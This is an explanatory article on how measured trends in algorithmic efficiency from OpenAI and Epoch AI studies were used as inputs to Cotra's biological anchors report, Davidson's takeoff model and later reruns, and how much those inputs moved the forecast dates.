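# How measured algorithmic-efficiency trends were used in AI timelines and takeoff models

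## How OpenAI and Epoch measured algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic progress in AI is improvement in training methods that lowers the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Researchers count that computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs during training. If matching last year's image classifier takes half as many FLOP this year, the halving time is twelve months. Some writers call this a twelve-month doubling time in algorithmic efficiency.

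Forecasters usually estimate when human-level AI will arrive by guessing how much computation its training would take, then working out when some developer will have that much. Faster chips and bigger budgets bring the date closer, and better algorithms do too because they reduce the computation required. A forecaster who left out algorithmic progress would therefore predict too late a date. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report (2020), Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff (2023) and Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" (2024) each used measurements of this progress available at the time. The main measurements came from a 2020 study by the AI company OpenAI and two later studies, from 2022 and 2024, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

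### Effective compute and the shared formula

A convenient approach is to keep the target fixed and count each operation for more as algorithms improve. Physical compute is the number of operations a developer performs in training. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020, counts as 10²⁵ FLOP in 2020 terms. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary of the company's study, likens this to adjusting dollars for inflation, although an operation accomplishes more each year rather than less.

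Because the two factors multiply, their orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) add. The calculation at the core of the forecasts is then a division:

> years to the target = OOMs still to cover ÷ (OOMs per year from physical compute + OOMs per year from algorithms)

For the physical term, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives growth of about 5 times a year, or 0.70 OOMs, in the most compute-intensive models. If the target were six OOMs beyond the largest training runs so far, a number chosen only for illustration, growth in physical compute alone would reach it in about 8.6 years. Better algorithms would shorten that time by an amount that depends on the last term in the formula, which is much harder to measure.

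### OpenAI's AlexNet study

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) tracked the decline in the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. They used the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. The threshold was 79.1% "top-5" accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, where an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. They trained open-source versions of later designs from scratch, with little tuning, and recorded how many passes through the training images each one needed to match AlexNet. They then multiplied the number of passes by the number of images and the FLOP per image to get the total compute.

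By 2019 the most efficient design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the computation required halved every 16 months. Moore's law, the long-standing hardware trend, would have yielded an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

The trend rests on very few data points. Hernandez and Brown compared sixteen models, but only six ever held the record for reaching AlexNet's accuracy with the least training compute: AlexNet itself, GoogLeNet (4.3 times less compute than AlexNet), MobileNet (11), two versions of ShuffleNet (21 and 25) and EfficientNet (44). The EfficientNet result relies on training figures from that model's creators. Small training choices also affected the measured gains. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the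 overall gain would have been 30 times instead of 44. Shrinking the training steps on a smoother schedule often raised the measured efficiency of newer models by a factor of two to four.

Hernandez and Brown also found a halving time of 17 months for matching the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger classifier from 2015. They were surprised that this was so close to the figure for AlexNet. In translation, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less computation, a halving time of six months. They found still faster gains in Go and the video game Dota, but put these in a separate category because they covered a year or less and came mostly from single research groups.

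They said it was unclear whether the trend would hold for other tasks, since all of theirs had attracted heavy investment and seen large progress, and they declined to say whether it would continue. They also thought that 44 was probably too low as a measure of progress in image classification, because the method starts from AlexNet and gives no credit for the advances that made AlexNet possible. They guessed that scaling up an earlier game-playing system until it could play Go at AlphaGo's level might easily have taken a thousand times more compute than AlphaGo did.

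In a section they called more speculative, Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute in the largest training runs grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in training compute by the 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. The forecasters later projected the same combination of hardware and algorithmic progress forward.

### Epoch's fitted models

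The close match between 16 and 17 months did not hold across a wider range of accuracy thresholds. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated halving times for several ImageNet accuracies, this time counting only the model's first guess. The halving time was 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, 5.4 months at 84%, and 0.67 months at 88%. Old designs can reach a low threshold with somewhat more compute, so new designs save little. But a high threshold may be almost out of reach for an old design at any compute budget, and then nearly all the improvement looks algorithmic.

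To avoid picking a bar, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one statistical model to the published results of more than a hundred image classifiers. In it, accuracy depends on an effective compute term and an effective data term. The compute term has the form

> C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

so a later publication date and a bigger training run can both raise accuracy, and the two coefficients set the exchange rate between them. The halving time is ln 2 × α_compute ÷ α_year. With the fitted values, 0.154 and 0.159, this comes to about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu then repeated the fit on many resampled versions of the data and reported the average, 8.95 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. That interval easily contains OpenAI's 16.

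They offered two explanations for their faster central estimate. AlexNet's accuracy is a low threshold, and someone who retrains an old model today benefits from modern software libraries without noticing, which makes the old model look better than it was. They also warned that the constant yearly rate was an assumption. They had too little data to tell whether progress had sped up or slowed down.

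Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, carried the approach over to text, which matters more to anyone forecasting human-level AI. They gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard text collections (two versions of WikiText, and Penn Treebank). Their starting point was a scaling law, an empirical formula that relates a model's prediction error to its number of parameters N and the amount of training text D. They added time to both terms:

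> error = A ÷ N^α × e^(−a·t) + B ÷ D^β × e^(−b·t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b measure how quickly newer methods reach the same result with fewer parameters or less text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions of the model on held-out data. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

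In the version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year, Ho and colleagues kept the headline estimate of about 8 months but gave a much less precise 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. They also noted that extrapolating their trend over 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, but that they could not observe even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in the data. That may be expected, since developers in 2014 did not train language models on enormous amounts of compute.

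Better algorithms and bigger training runs also tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Whitfill (2025) showed in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that if the developers with the best methods in a given year also train the largest models, the fit will attribute to size some of the gains from better methods, and the measured rate of progress will be too low. If the best methods go with smaller runs, the measured rate will be too high. The effect could be large. In an Epoch AI explainer on software progress, a co-author of the language study conceded that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than the study's estimate.

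### Converting the rates

A halving time of h months multiplies efficiency by 2^(12/h) each year, or adds 3.61 ÷ h OOMs. The table applies this to the three central estimates and to three other rates: a slower halving time of 30 months, a 3-fold gain per year (Epoch AI's rounding of the 2024 result), and a 6-fold gain per year (the main figure Epoch AI lists from a later study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025)).

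| Halving time | Efficiency gain per year | OOMs per year | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 1.32 times | 0.12 | slower alternative |
| 16 months | 1.68 times | 0.23 | Hernandez and Brown |
| 9 months | 2.5 times | 0.40 | Erdil and Besiroglu |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 0.45 | Ho and colleagues |
| 7.6 months | 3 times | 0.48 | rounded form of the 8-month rate |
| 4.6 months | 6 times | 0.78 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* |

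In the example above, with six OOMs to cover and physical compute growing by 0.70 OOMs a year, OpenAI's 16 months gives a wait of 6.5 years and Epoch's 8 months gives 5.2. Doubling the speed of algorithmic progress shortens the wait by little more than a year because physical compute accounts for most of the growth. If physical compute grew by only 0.2 OOMs a year, the same change would cut the wait from 14 years to 9. The uncertainty within one study can matter more than the choice between studies, since at 0.70 OOMs a year the two ends of Erdil and Besiroglu's interval give about 3.5 and 7.1 years.

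*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still includes both of these older measurements, the 8.4-month and 9-month rates, among its inputs.

### Why no single rate need exist

With a fitted model, researchers don't have to choose a performance threshold, but they do have to assume that algorithmic efficiency is a single multiplier that applies equally to small and large training runs. If some methods help more as runs get bigger, the measured efficiency gain depends on the size of the run.

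Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern Transformer, reverted its components one at a time to older versions, and measured how much more compute the model needed after each reversal. Most of the individual changes made less than a twofold difference. They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older design that dominated language modelling before 2017. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy performance level and 29 times as efficient at a harder one, which takes more compute to reach.

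Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the scale of 2023 training runs and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or a factor of about 2.1 per year. They attributed 88% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefit grows with compute: the move from LSTMs to Transformers, and the 2022 switch from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, which corrected the balance between model size and training data.

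*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, describes a thought experiment in which developers adopt the Transformer in 2018 and then change only the size of their training runs until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at the 2025 scale than at the 2018 scale, Epoch's method would record a further tenfold algorithmic improvement over those seven years, although nobody had improved an algorithm.

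The choice of comparison can even determine whether efficiency appears to improve. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large Transformers that all use "mixture of experts", a technique that activates only part of the model at a time. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not grow relative to ordinary Transformers, where the advantage stays at a factor of two.

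The strength of this evidence is debatable. The Transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and one objection in Epoch AI's explainer is that the argument extrapolates across five orders of magnitude of compute. The explainer also suggests that better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test, accounts for much of the measured gain. That seems plausible, particularly since their reconstruction is about 6.5 times smaller than Epoch's 22,000. But Ho and colleagues themselves warned that their extrapolation ignored scale, so the basic point does not depend on the exact size of the Transformer's advantage.

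*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the difference in two equations. The usual assumption is that capability C equals algorithmic quality A times training compute T. In an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. The paper also suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. In that case, researchers short of compute might have found different improvements, and past data would be of little use in estimating how many.

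The two rates in the forecasting formula may not be independent. Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, could slow algorithmic progress considerably. In the slow-hardware version of the example, the 9-year answer assumed that algorithms would keep adding 0.45 OOMs a year despite the slower growth in physical compute. If that contribution shrank too, the wait would be longer than 9 years, and it would approach 30 years if the contribution vanished.

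## Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report

Forecasters compared computers with brains long before anyone measured algorithmic progress. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, based on the number of operations per second the brain performs. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, instead estimated how much computation it would take to train a system with roughly the capacity of a brain. She assumed this amount would fall over the years as algorithms improved, and her main evidence for how fast was OpenAI's 16-month halving time.

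Transformative AI (TAI) is AI with at least as profound an impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. For each year, Cotra compared a probability distribution over the computation needed to train such a system with a single estimate of the computation that the best-funded developer could afford. The share of the distribution below that estimate is the probability that somebody could afford the training run that year.

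Cotra let better algorithms lower the requirement instead of raising effective compute, which comes to the same arithmetic.

### The training requirement

Most of Cotra's work went into the requirement with 2020 algorithms. For her three "neural network" anchors she used

> training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in a second. Cotra put it at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she thought 2020 designs were somewhat less efficient than evolution's. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴. The last two factors, K × P^α, give the number of training examples, roughly 10¹³, which she extrapolated from existing models with an exponent α of about 0.8.

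H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. This may be about a second for predicting the next word, but could be months or years for learning a difficult new skill. With H at one second, the central values multiply to 10²⁹ FLOP, and each tenfold increase in H multiplies the total by ten. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into short, medium and long anchors, each covering a factor of a thousand.

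She added three anchors that rest on other comparisons:

- The genome anchor keeps the formula but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸, and assumes horizons of a year or more.
- The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32, about 10²⁴ FLOP, and adjusts it upwards because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones.
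- The evolution anchor adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Cotra then ruled out compute requirements below 10²³ FLOP and partly discounted those up to 10²⁷. DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million to train, and she reasoned that if that much compute were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it. Finally, she weighted the six anchors, leaving 10% for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low, in which case the model assumes no transformative AI this century.

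### What developers can afford

Cotra also projected hardware prices and spending. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and to level off after about six orders of magnitude of improvement. She projected that spending on the largest training run would rise from a few million dollars to $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

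These inputs imply that physical compute grows by about 0.27 orders of magnitude a year after 2025. Spending reaches its ceiling in the early 2040s and then rises only as fast as the economy, which slows growth in physical compute to about 0.13 orders of magnitude a year, nearly all of it from cheaper hardware.

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists the resulting probabilities as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 because she thought the reasons to expect an earlier or later date roughly cancelled out. She considered any median from 2040 to 2080 plausible. Later writers give the forecast's median as 2050, 2052 or 2053.

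### How Cotra chose the algorithmic rate

Cotra began her discussion of algorithms by warning, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Of the model's four main components (the 2020 requirement, algorithmic progress, hardware prices and spending), she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Scott Alexander quotes her warning in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

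Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She also noted a 13-month halving time for commercial software that solves mixed integer programs, a type of optimisation problem, over the 21 years to 2017. The only other systematic study she knew of was Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). Cotra did not examine it closely, because Grace wrote most of it before the deep learning boom and its results were hard to convert into halving times. She relied instead on the judgment of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, one of her advisers, who knew the study and thought it consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

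Cotra then lowered the rate for transformative models. Image classification and integer programming have clear benchmarks, and large groups of researchers can work directly on reaching them with less computation. Researchers couldn't do this for a transformative model because nobody had trained one, so progress would have to come indirectly, for instance from techniques developed for image classifiers that happened to carry over. A transformative model might also need advances in several partly separate abilities, such as vision, language and motor control, before the computation needed to train it halved.

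Cotra acknowledged "massive room for judgment" here and expected some readers to adjust in the opposite direction. One reason to do so is that translation, which had a six-month halving time, is arguably closer to a general ability than image classification is.

She set a separate halving time for each anchor and a cap on the total gain after 2020:

| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time | Cap on gains |
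|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 years | 2 OOMs |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 3 OOMs |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 3 OOMs |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 4 OOMs |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 5 OOMs |

Anchors that require more compute generally have faster progress and higher caps, because the report assumes that harder problems leave more room for improvement. The probability-weighted average halving time is about 29 months. The gains follow an S-curve on a logarithmic scale, steady at first and then flattening towards the cap. Even without the flattening, every anchor would reach its cap within 20 to 33 years.

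### How far the halving time moves the date

A simplified calculation, which is not Cotra's own, shows how much depends on the rate. Take a gap of 12 OOMs, roughly the distance from AlphaStar to the medium-horizon anchor. Alexander reports that the model's estimates barely change if one keeps only an anchor of about this size. Physical compute grows either by 0.45 OOMs a year, which lies between the rates Cotra's inputs imply before and after 2025, or by 0.1, a little less than they imply once spending reaches its ceiling. The formula from the previous section then gives these waits:

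| Halving time | OOMs per year from algorithms | Wait with physical compute at 0.45 | Wait with physical compute at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 0.12 | 21 years | 54 years |
| 16 months | 0.23 | 18 years | 37 years |
| 8 months | 0.45 | 13 years | 22 years |

Replacing Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress with OpenAI's shortens the timeline by about three years while spending grows quickly, and by more than seventeen when spending grows slowly. Cotra's median of 2052 falls about a decade after spending reaches its ceiling, in the period when the algorithmic rate should matter most.

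That holds only if algorithms can keep improving. In the fast-spending case with an 8-month halving time, they contribute six OOMs over the 13 years, twice what Cotra allowed for the medium-horizon anchor. If algorithmic progress stops at her cap of three OOMs, physical compute must provide the other nine. That takes 20 years at 0.45 OOMs a year, so all three halving times give a wait of 20 or 21 years. At 0.1 OOMs a year, they all give 90 years. Shortening the halving time in a model like this without raising the cap therefore changes the date very little, which may lead readers to conclude wrongly that algorithmic progress is unimportant.

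Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put predictions from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, into Cotra's model. The superforecasters' median prediction implied that algorithmic progress would halve compute requirements every 1.6 years, faster than any of Cotra's halving times. But their other inputs were more pessimistic than Cotra's and more than offset the faster progress, so the probability that a transformative training run would be affordable by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%. Even their most aggressive inputs gave only 32%.

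### Criticism of the rate

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole model added little to the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Nostalgebraist also said, almost in passing, that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. Alexander rejected the main charge. He replied that continued hardware progress was one background assumption among many, and that the model was still useful for turning it into a date. But he thought Nostalgebraist's passing criticism identified the real weakness, which was that a complicated model depended on one or two loosely estimated numbers.

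In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn, who later worked at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra and thought transformative AI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040. He also called the model overconfident because it used fixed values for the algorithmic and hardware halving times, and he thought it should have used distributions that change over time. Cotra had already agreed, when discussing her draft, that the algorithmic input needed a wide range of uncertainty, and had named it among the most important directions for further research.

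This seems right to me as a diagnosis of the early tail in particular.

The model used a fixed halving time of two or three years, which ruled out one of eight months, so it could produce early dates only if the training requirement was low. According to Alexander, the model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's typical estimate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the method altogether, partly by applying its rate of algorithmic progress to the past. He argued that if the computing requirement halves only every two or three years, the techniques of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much computing power as AlphaGo used. He found that absurd. Hernandez and Brown had guessed a factor of a thousand for an earlier Go system.

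The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who admired Cotra's framework, drew a milder conclusion. He thought that ordinary progress might well be slower than one halving every 2.5 years, but that important new ideas arrive about once a decade and make average progress faster than that. On this view, the framework can stay but should assume a faster rate, although the timing of the gains becomes very hard to predict.

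In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for bounding the date. That defence works better for the late end of the range than for the early end, where the slow rate of algorithmic progress assumed in the report caused the most error.

### How much of the error came from algorithms

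Alexander blames the forecast's lateness mainly on its assumption about algorithmic progress. He cites John Crox's comparison of Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's later data. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They expected algorithmic progress to contribute about 1.3-fold a year, but the measured rate was 3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the underestimate.

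Cotra's 30-month halving time is 0.36 OOMs a year slower than a 3-fold yearly gain. Had she used OpenAI's 16-month halving time unchanged, the gap would still have been 0.25 OOMs a year. Her decision to slow the rate therefore accounts for about 30% of the shortfall, and OpenAI's figure accounts for the other 70%. Alexander attributes the larger part to AlexNet's low accuracy threshold.

Alexander also says that correcting the algorithmic rate alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. With a gap of 12 OOMs and Crox's growth rates, that correction cuts the wait from about 22 years to 13, but if Cotra's three-OOM cap stays in place, the wait is still about 20 years. At 3-fold a year, algorithmic progress would have reached that cap by late 2026. The caps therefore explain a good part of the error that Alexander attributes to the rate.

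### Revisions to the input

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* kept Cotra's general structure of investment, hardware prices, algorithmic progress and a training requirement, but derived the requirement from scaling laws rather than comparisons with brains. Cotra had looked at progress in image classification and used her own judgement to assume a slower rate. Epoch AI multiplied the measured progress in vision by a probability distribution for how well it transfers to a transformative task. This distribution is still subjective, but users can see and change it, and its uncertainty carries through to the forecast date.

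In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The largest reason was that she now thought automating most of the work in AI research would be enough, which could require a smaller model and shorter training horizons. She also raised her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 nearly tenfold.

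Cotra described her old projections of algorithmic progress as simple trendlines she had not thought much about, but she did not give a new halving time. She objected to assuming that the rate would continue regardless of what developers do. She reasoned that profitable AI products would attract more money for research and that AI systems could take over parts of the research, so progress should be faster than the historical trend. She credited the researcher Carl Shulman with the point and Tom Davidson with working it out in detail.

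## Davidson's 2023 takeoff model and its later reruns

Tom Davidson, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, built a model in which algorithmic progress depends on how much research people and AI systems do. His main question was how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. His median estimate was about three years, according to a summary Open Philanthropy published in 2023.

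Davidson weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. He counts a task as one AI can "readily" automate if organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year and have enough computing power to replace the people who do it. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can perform nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

### How the Full Takeoff Model works

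Davidson's Full Takeoff Model splits the effective compute of the largest training run into three factors:

> effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software here means algorithmic efficiency.

Davidson guessed that training AGI takes about four OOMs more effective compute than training AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, and the model uses this gap as an input. The evidence for its size is thin and inconsistent. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and Davidson thought two more improvements of that size might close the gap, which suggests five OOMs. The relation between brain size and IQ in humans suggests about two. He considered anything from one to eight OOMs plausible.

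At first, human investment drives most of the growth in effective compute. Davidson assumes that governments and companies "wake up" to AI's potential when it can automate about 6% of tasks, and then raise spending as fast as they can. Effective compute initially grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, then by 0.4 once developers can no longer increase the share of the world's chips that goes to the largest training run. At these rates, it takes about eight years to grow by four orders of magnitude.

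AI automation shortens this. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* puts three production functions at the core of the model, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines labour, capital and AI, and lets one input partly replace another. If AI takes over half the tasks in a research field, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, but the tasks left to people then limit output. Davidson's best guess is a total gain of twofold to eightfold, depending on how many AI systems are running. In software research, the computing power available for experiments can also limit output.

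Better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI does more of the research that improves software. Davidson estimated that automation makes takeoff about 2.5 times as fast.

### Three years to takeoff and a median of 2043

The simple calculation gives a takeoff of eight years. Adding some frictions it leaves out lengthens this to about twelve, and AI automation then cuts it to five. The three-year answer is the median, 2.9 years, of 10,000 simulations that Davidson ran with randomly drawn inputs. The median is below five years because the simulations tended to have a smaller gap and some made AI research easier to automate than other work. Large gaps were less common because they would often imply that existing AI could already automate more than it does. One simulation in ten gave a takeoff below 0.8 years, and one in ten gave a takeoff above 12.5.

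In the same simulations, listed in *Monte Carlo analysis*, the median date for full automation is 2043, and 11% of runs do not reach it before 2100. The model's technical description gives a slightly later median date of 2045 for AGI and a median takeoff length of 3.6 years.

Davidson compared his estimate of 2043 with a median of 2053 for Cotra's model, although he used her distribution for the training requirement. He attributed about six years of the difference to AI systems that speed up progress before AGI arrives, and about two to faster growth in spending. Almost none of the difference comes from assuming faster human-driven algorithmic progress. Davidson expected software efficiency to grow at 31% a year after the wake-up, barely above the 28% he took from Cotra. These are continuous growth rates, so 31% means efficiency doubles every 2.2 years.

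### How the halving time sets the returns to research

Davidson could not simply enter a halving time, because the model has to work out how software responds when research effort changes. He needed the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input:

> growth of software = r × growth of cumulative research input

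In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimated r by dividing the historical growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research input. OpenAI's 16-month halving time corresponds to efficiency growth of 52% a year. For research input, he used estimates by Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of Epoch's later studies, based on the number of people publishing papers. These showed growth of about 20% a year for computer vision. The result was 2.6, which Davidson rounded to 2.5.

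He then halved this to 1.25. Most measurements he knew of showed efficiency doubling every one to two years, but he followed Cotra in assuming that progress towards AGI would be about half as fast as progress in image classification. He called this assumption conservative and noted that it might be wrong because some improvements save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so the compute needed for AGI could be falling faster than the compute needed for image classifiers.

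The halving time therefore determines both how fast software improves while people do the research and how much extra progress AI systems produce once they join in. Cotra's model included only the first effect.

Davidson's simple calculation without AI automation gives an estimate of the first. He expected research input to grow by 25% a year after the wake-up. Using a larger share of the world's chips covers one of the four orders of magnitude. The other three take about 7.5 years if r is 1.25, 5.5 years if r is 2.6, and 3.9 years if r is 4.6, the value that a nine-month halving time would imply.

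The second effect is clearest in the extreme case where AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers take a year to double the cumulative research input. The next doubling requires twice as much work. If r is above 1, software has more than doubled by then, so the same chips can run more than 2,000 researchers, who finish in less than a year. Progress keeps accelerating, which Davidson calls a software singularity. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before and progress tapers off.

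In this case, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. The table applies this formula to different halving times, using Davidson's figure of 20% annual growth in past research input for each. Only the value of r for the 16-month halving time is Davidson's own result.

| Halving time | Growth rate of software | r | Reduction in time from one doubling to the next |
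|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 28% | 1.4 | 18% |
| 16 months | 52% | 2.6 | 35% |
| 9 months | 92% | 4.6 | 42% |
| 8 months | 104% | 5.2 | 43% |

At Davidson's rounded value of r = 1.25, each doubling takes only 13% less time than the last. Using OpenAI's rate instead of Cotra's strengthens the feedback considerably. Going from OpenAI's rate to Epoch's adds much less, because a doubling always takes at least half as long as the one before, however high r is.

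The last two rows probably overstate r. The 8-month halving time is for language models, and Besiroglu estimated that research input in language processing grew by 36% a year, not 20%. Dividing by 36% gives an r of about 2.9. Davidson suspected that all these input figures were too high, and lower figures would raise r.

The value of r also determines how long the acceleration can last. Cotra capped the total gain from algorithms, whereas Davidson lets r decline steadily to zero as software approaches its physical limits. If the limit is ten OOMs away, an r that starts at 1.25 falls below 1 after two OOMs of progress, while an r that starts at 2.6 does so only after six. With a 30-month halving time, the first two OOMs take about 17 years, so software progress could become unable to accelerate on its own before the model's median date for AGI. Davidson still thought a software singularity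 was more likely than not.

### Davidson's sensitivity results

Davidson wrote in his summary that a more aggressive assumption about software would bring AGI two to five years closer and speed up takeoff. In the full report, he specified that using r = 2.5, the value before he halved it, would bring AGI about three years closer.

These changes are modest given that the input doubles. Before AI does much of the research, hardware and spending also drive effective compute, so a faster software rate affects only part of the total. When Davidson varied each input between its low and high values, he ranked the returns to software research fourth in importance for takeoff speed, behind, in order, the training requirement, the size of the gap, and the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel.

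Davidson's simulations covered values of r from 0.8 to 5, but he did not treat the measured rates as typical. He drew half the values from between 0.8 and his best guess of 1.25, and half from between 1.25 and 5, with each half spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Before any adjustment for implausible combinations, about a quarter of the draws fall below 1, where software progress cannot accelerate on its own, and only about a quarter exceed 2.6, the value implied by OpenAI's halving time.

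Davidson used a faster rate of software progress to estimate when superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would arrive. He expected it less than a year after AGI, partly because software "is already doubling roughly once per year" and AGI would increase the research effort more than tenfold. The first doubling after AGI would then take a month or less. If he had started from a doubling time of 2.5 years, it would have taken about three months by the same reasoning.

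A more detailed estimate in the full report starts from a doubling time of two years. Davidson supposes that 20,000 good researchers work on AI software, so a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He multiplies this by 100, because the easier discoveries will be gone by the time AGI arrives, and gets 4 million researcher-years. If a developer could run 100 million AGIs on research, a doubling would take them about two weeks, which Davidson rounds up to a month.

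The different rates can be partly reconciled, because Cotra's argument that researchers cannot work directly on a system nobody has trained no longer applies once AGI exists. But the calculation of r should then use the faster rate too, at least for the period after AGI.

Software progress also starts slowly in the simulations. Ten years before full automation, the median doubling time for software is 2.9 years. It falls to 2.4 years with five years left, 1.2 years with two left, and about ten weeks with one left. Simulated software progress therefore needs substantial help from AI to reach a doubling time of 1.2 years, although OpenAI had measured a pace almost as fast by 2019, when people did the research.

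### Crox's 2025 rerun

In 2025, John Crox updated the model with newer data. He started from its interactive version, in which the central scenario reaches full automation in 2040, and made two changes.

He first replaced the growth rates with Epoch's. Physical compute in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Together these give roughly 12-fold growth in effective compute, where the original settings gave 2.5-fold. (The comparison Alexander quotes has slightly different figures.)

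Crox also lowered the training requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². He estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute and could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He then used Davidson's assumptions about how much more effective compute full automation would require.

| Change to the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates for compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
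| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The lower requirement alone brings the date forward by eight years, and the new growth rates alone by five or six. Part of the shift from growth rates comes from physical compute, so the efficiency trend accounts for less than half of the revision. Crox's headline date of about 2030 is an average over three scenarios, and the slower ones assume that growth in compute and algorithms will weaken. Alexander suggested that a better algorithmic rate would have been almost enough to correct Cotra's forecast, but this is not true of Davidson's model.

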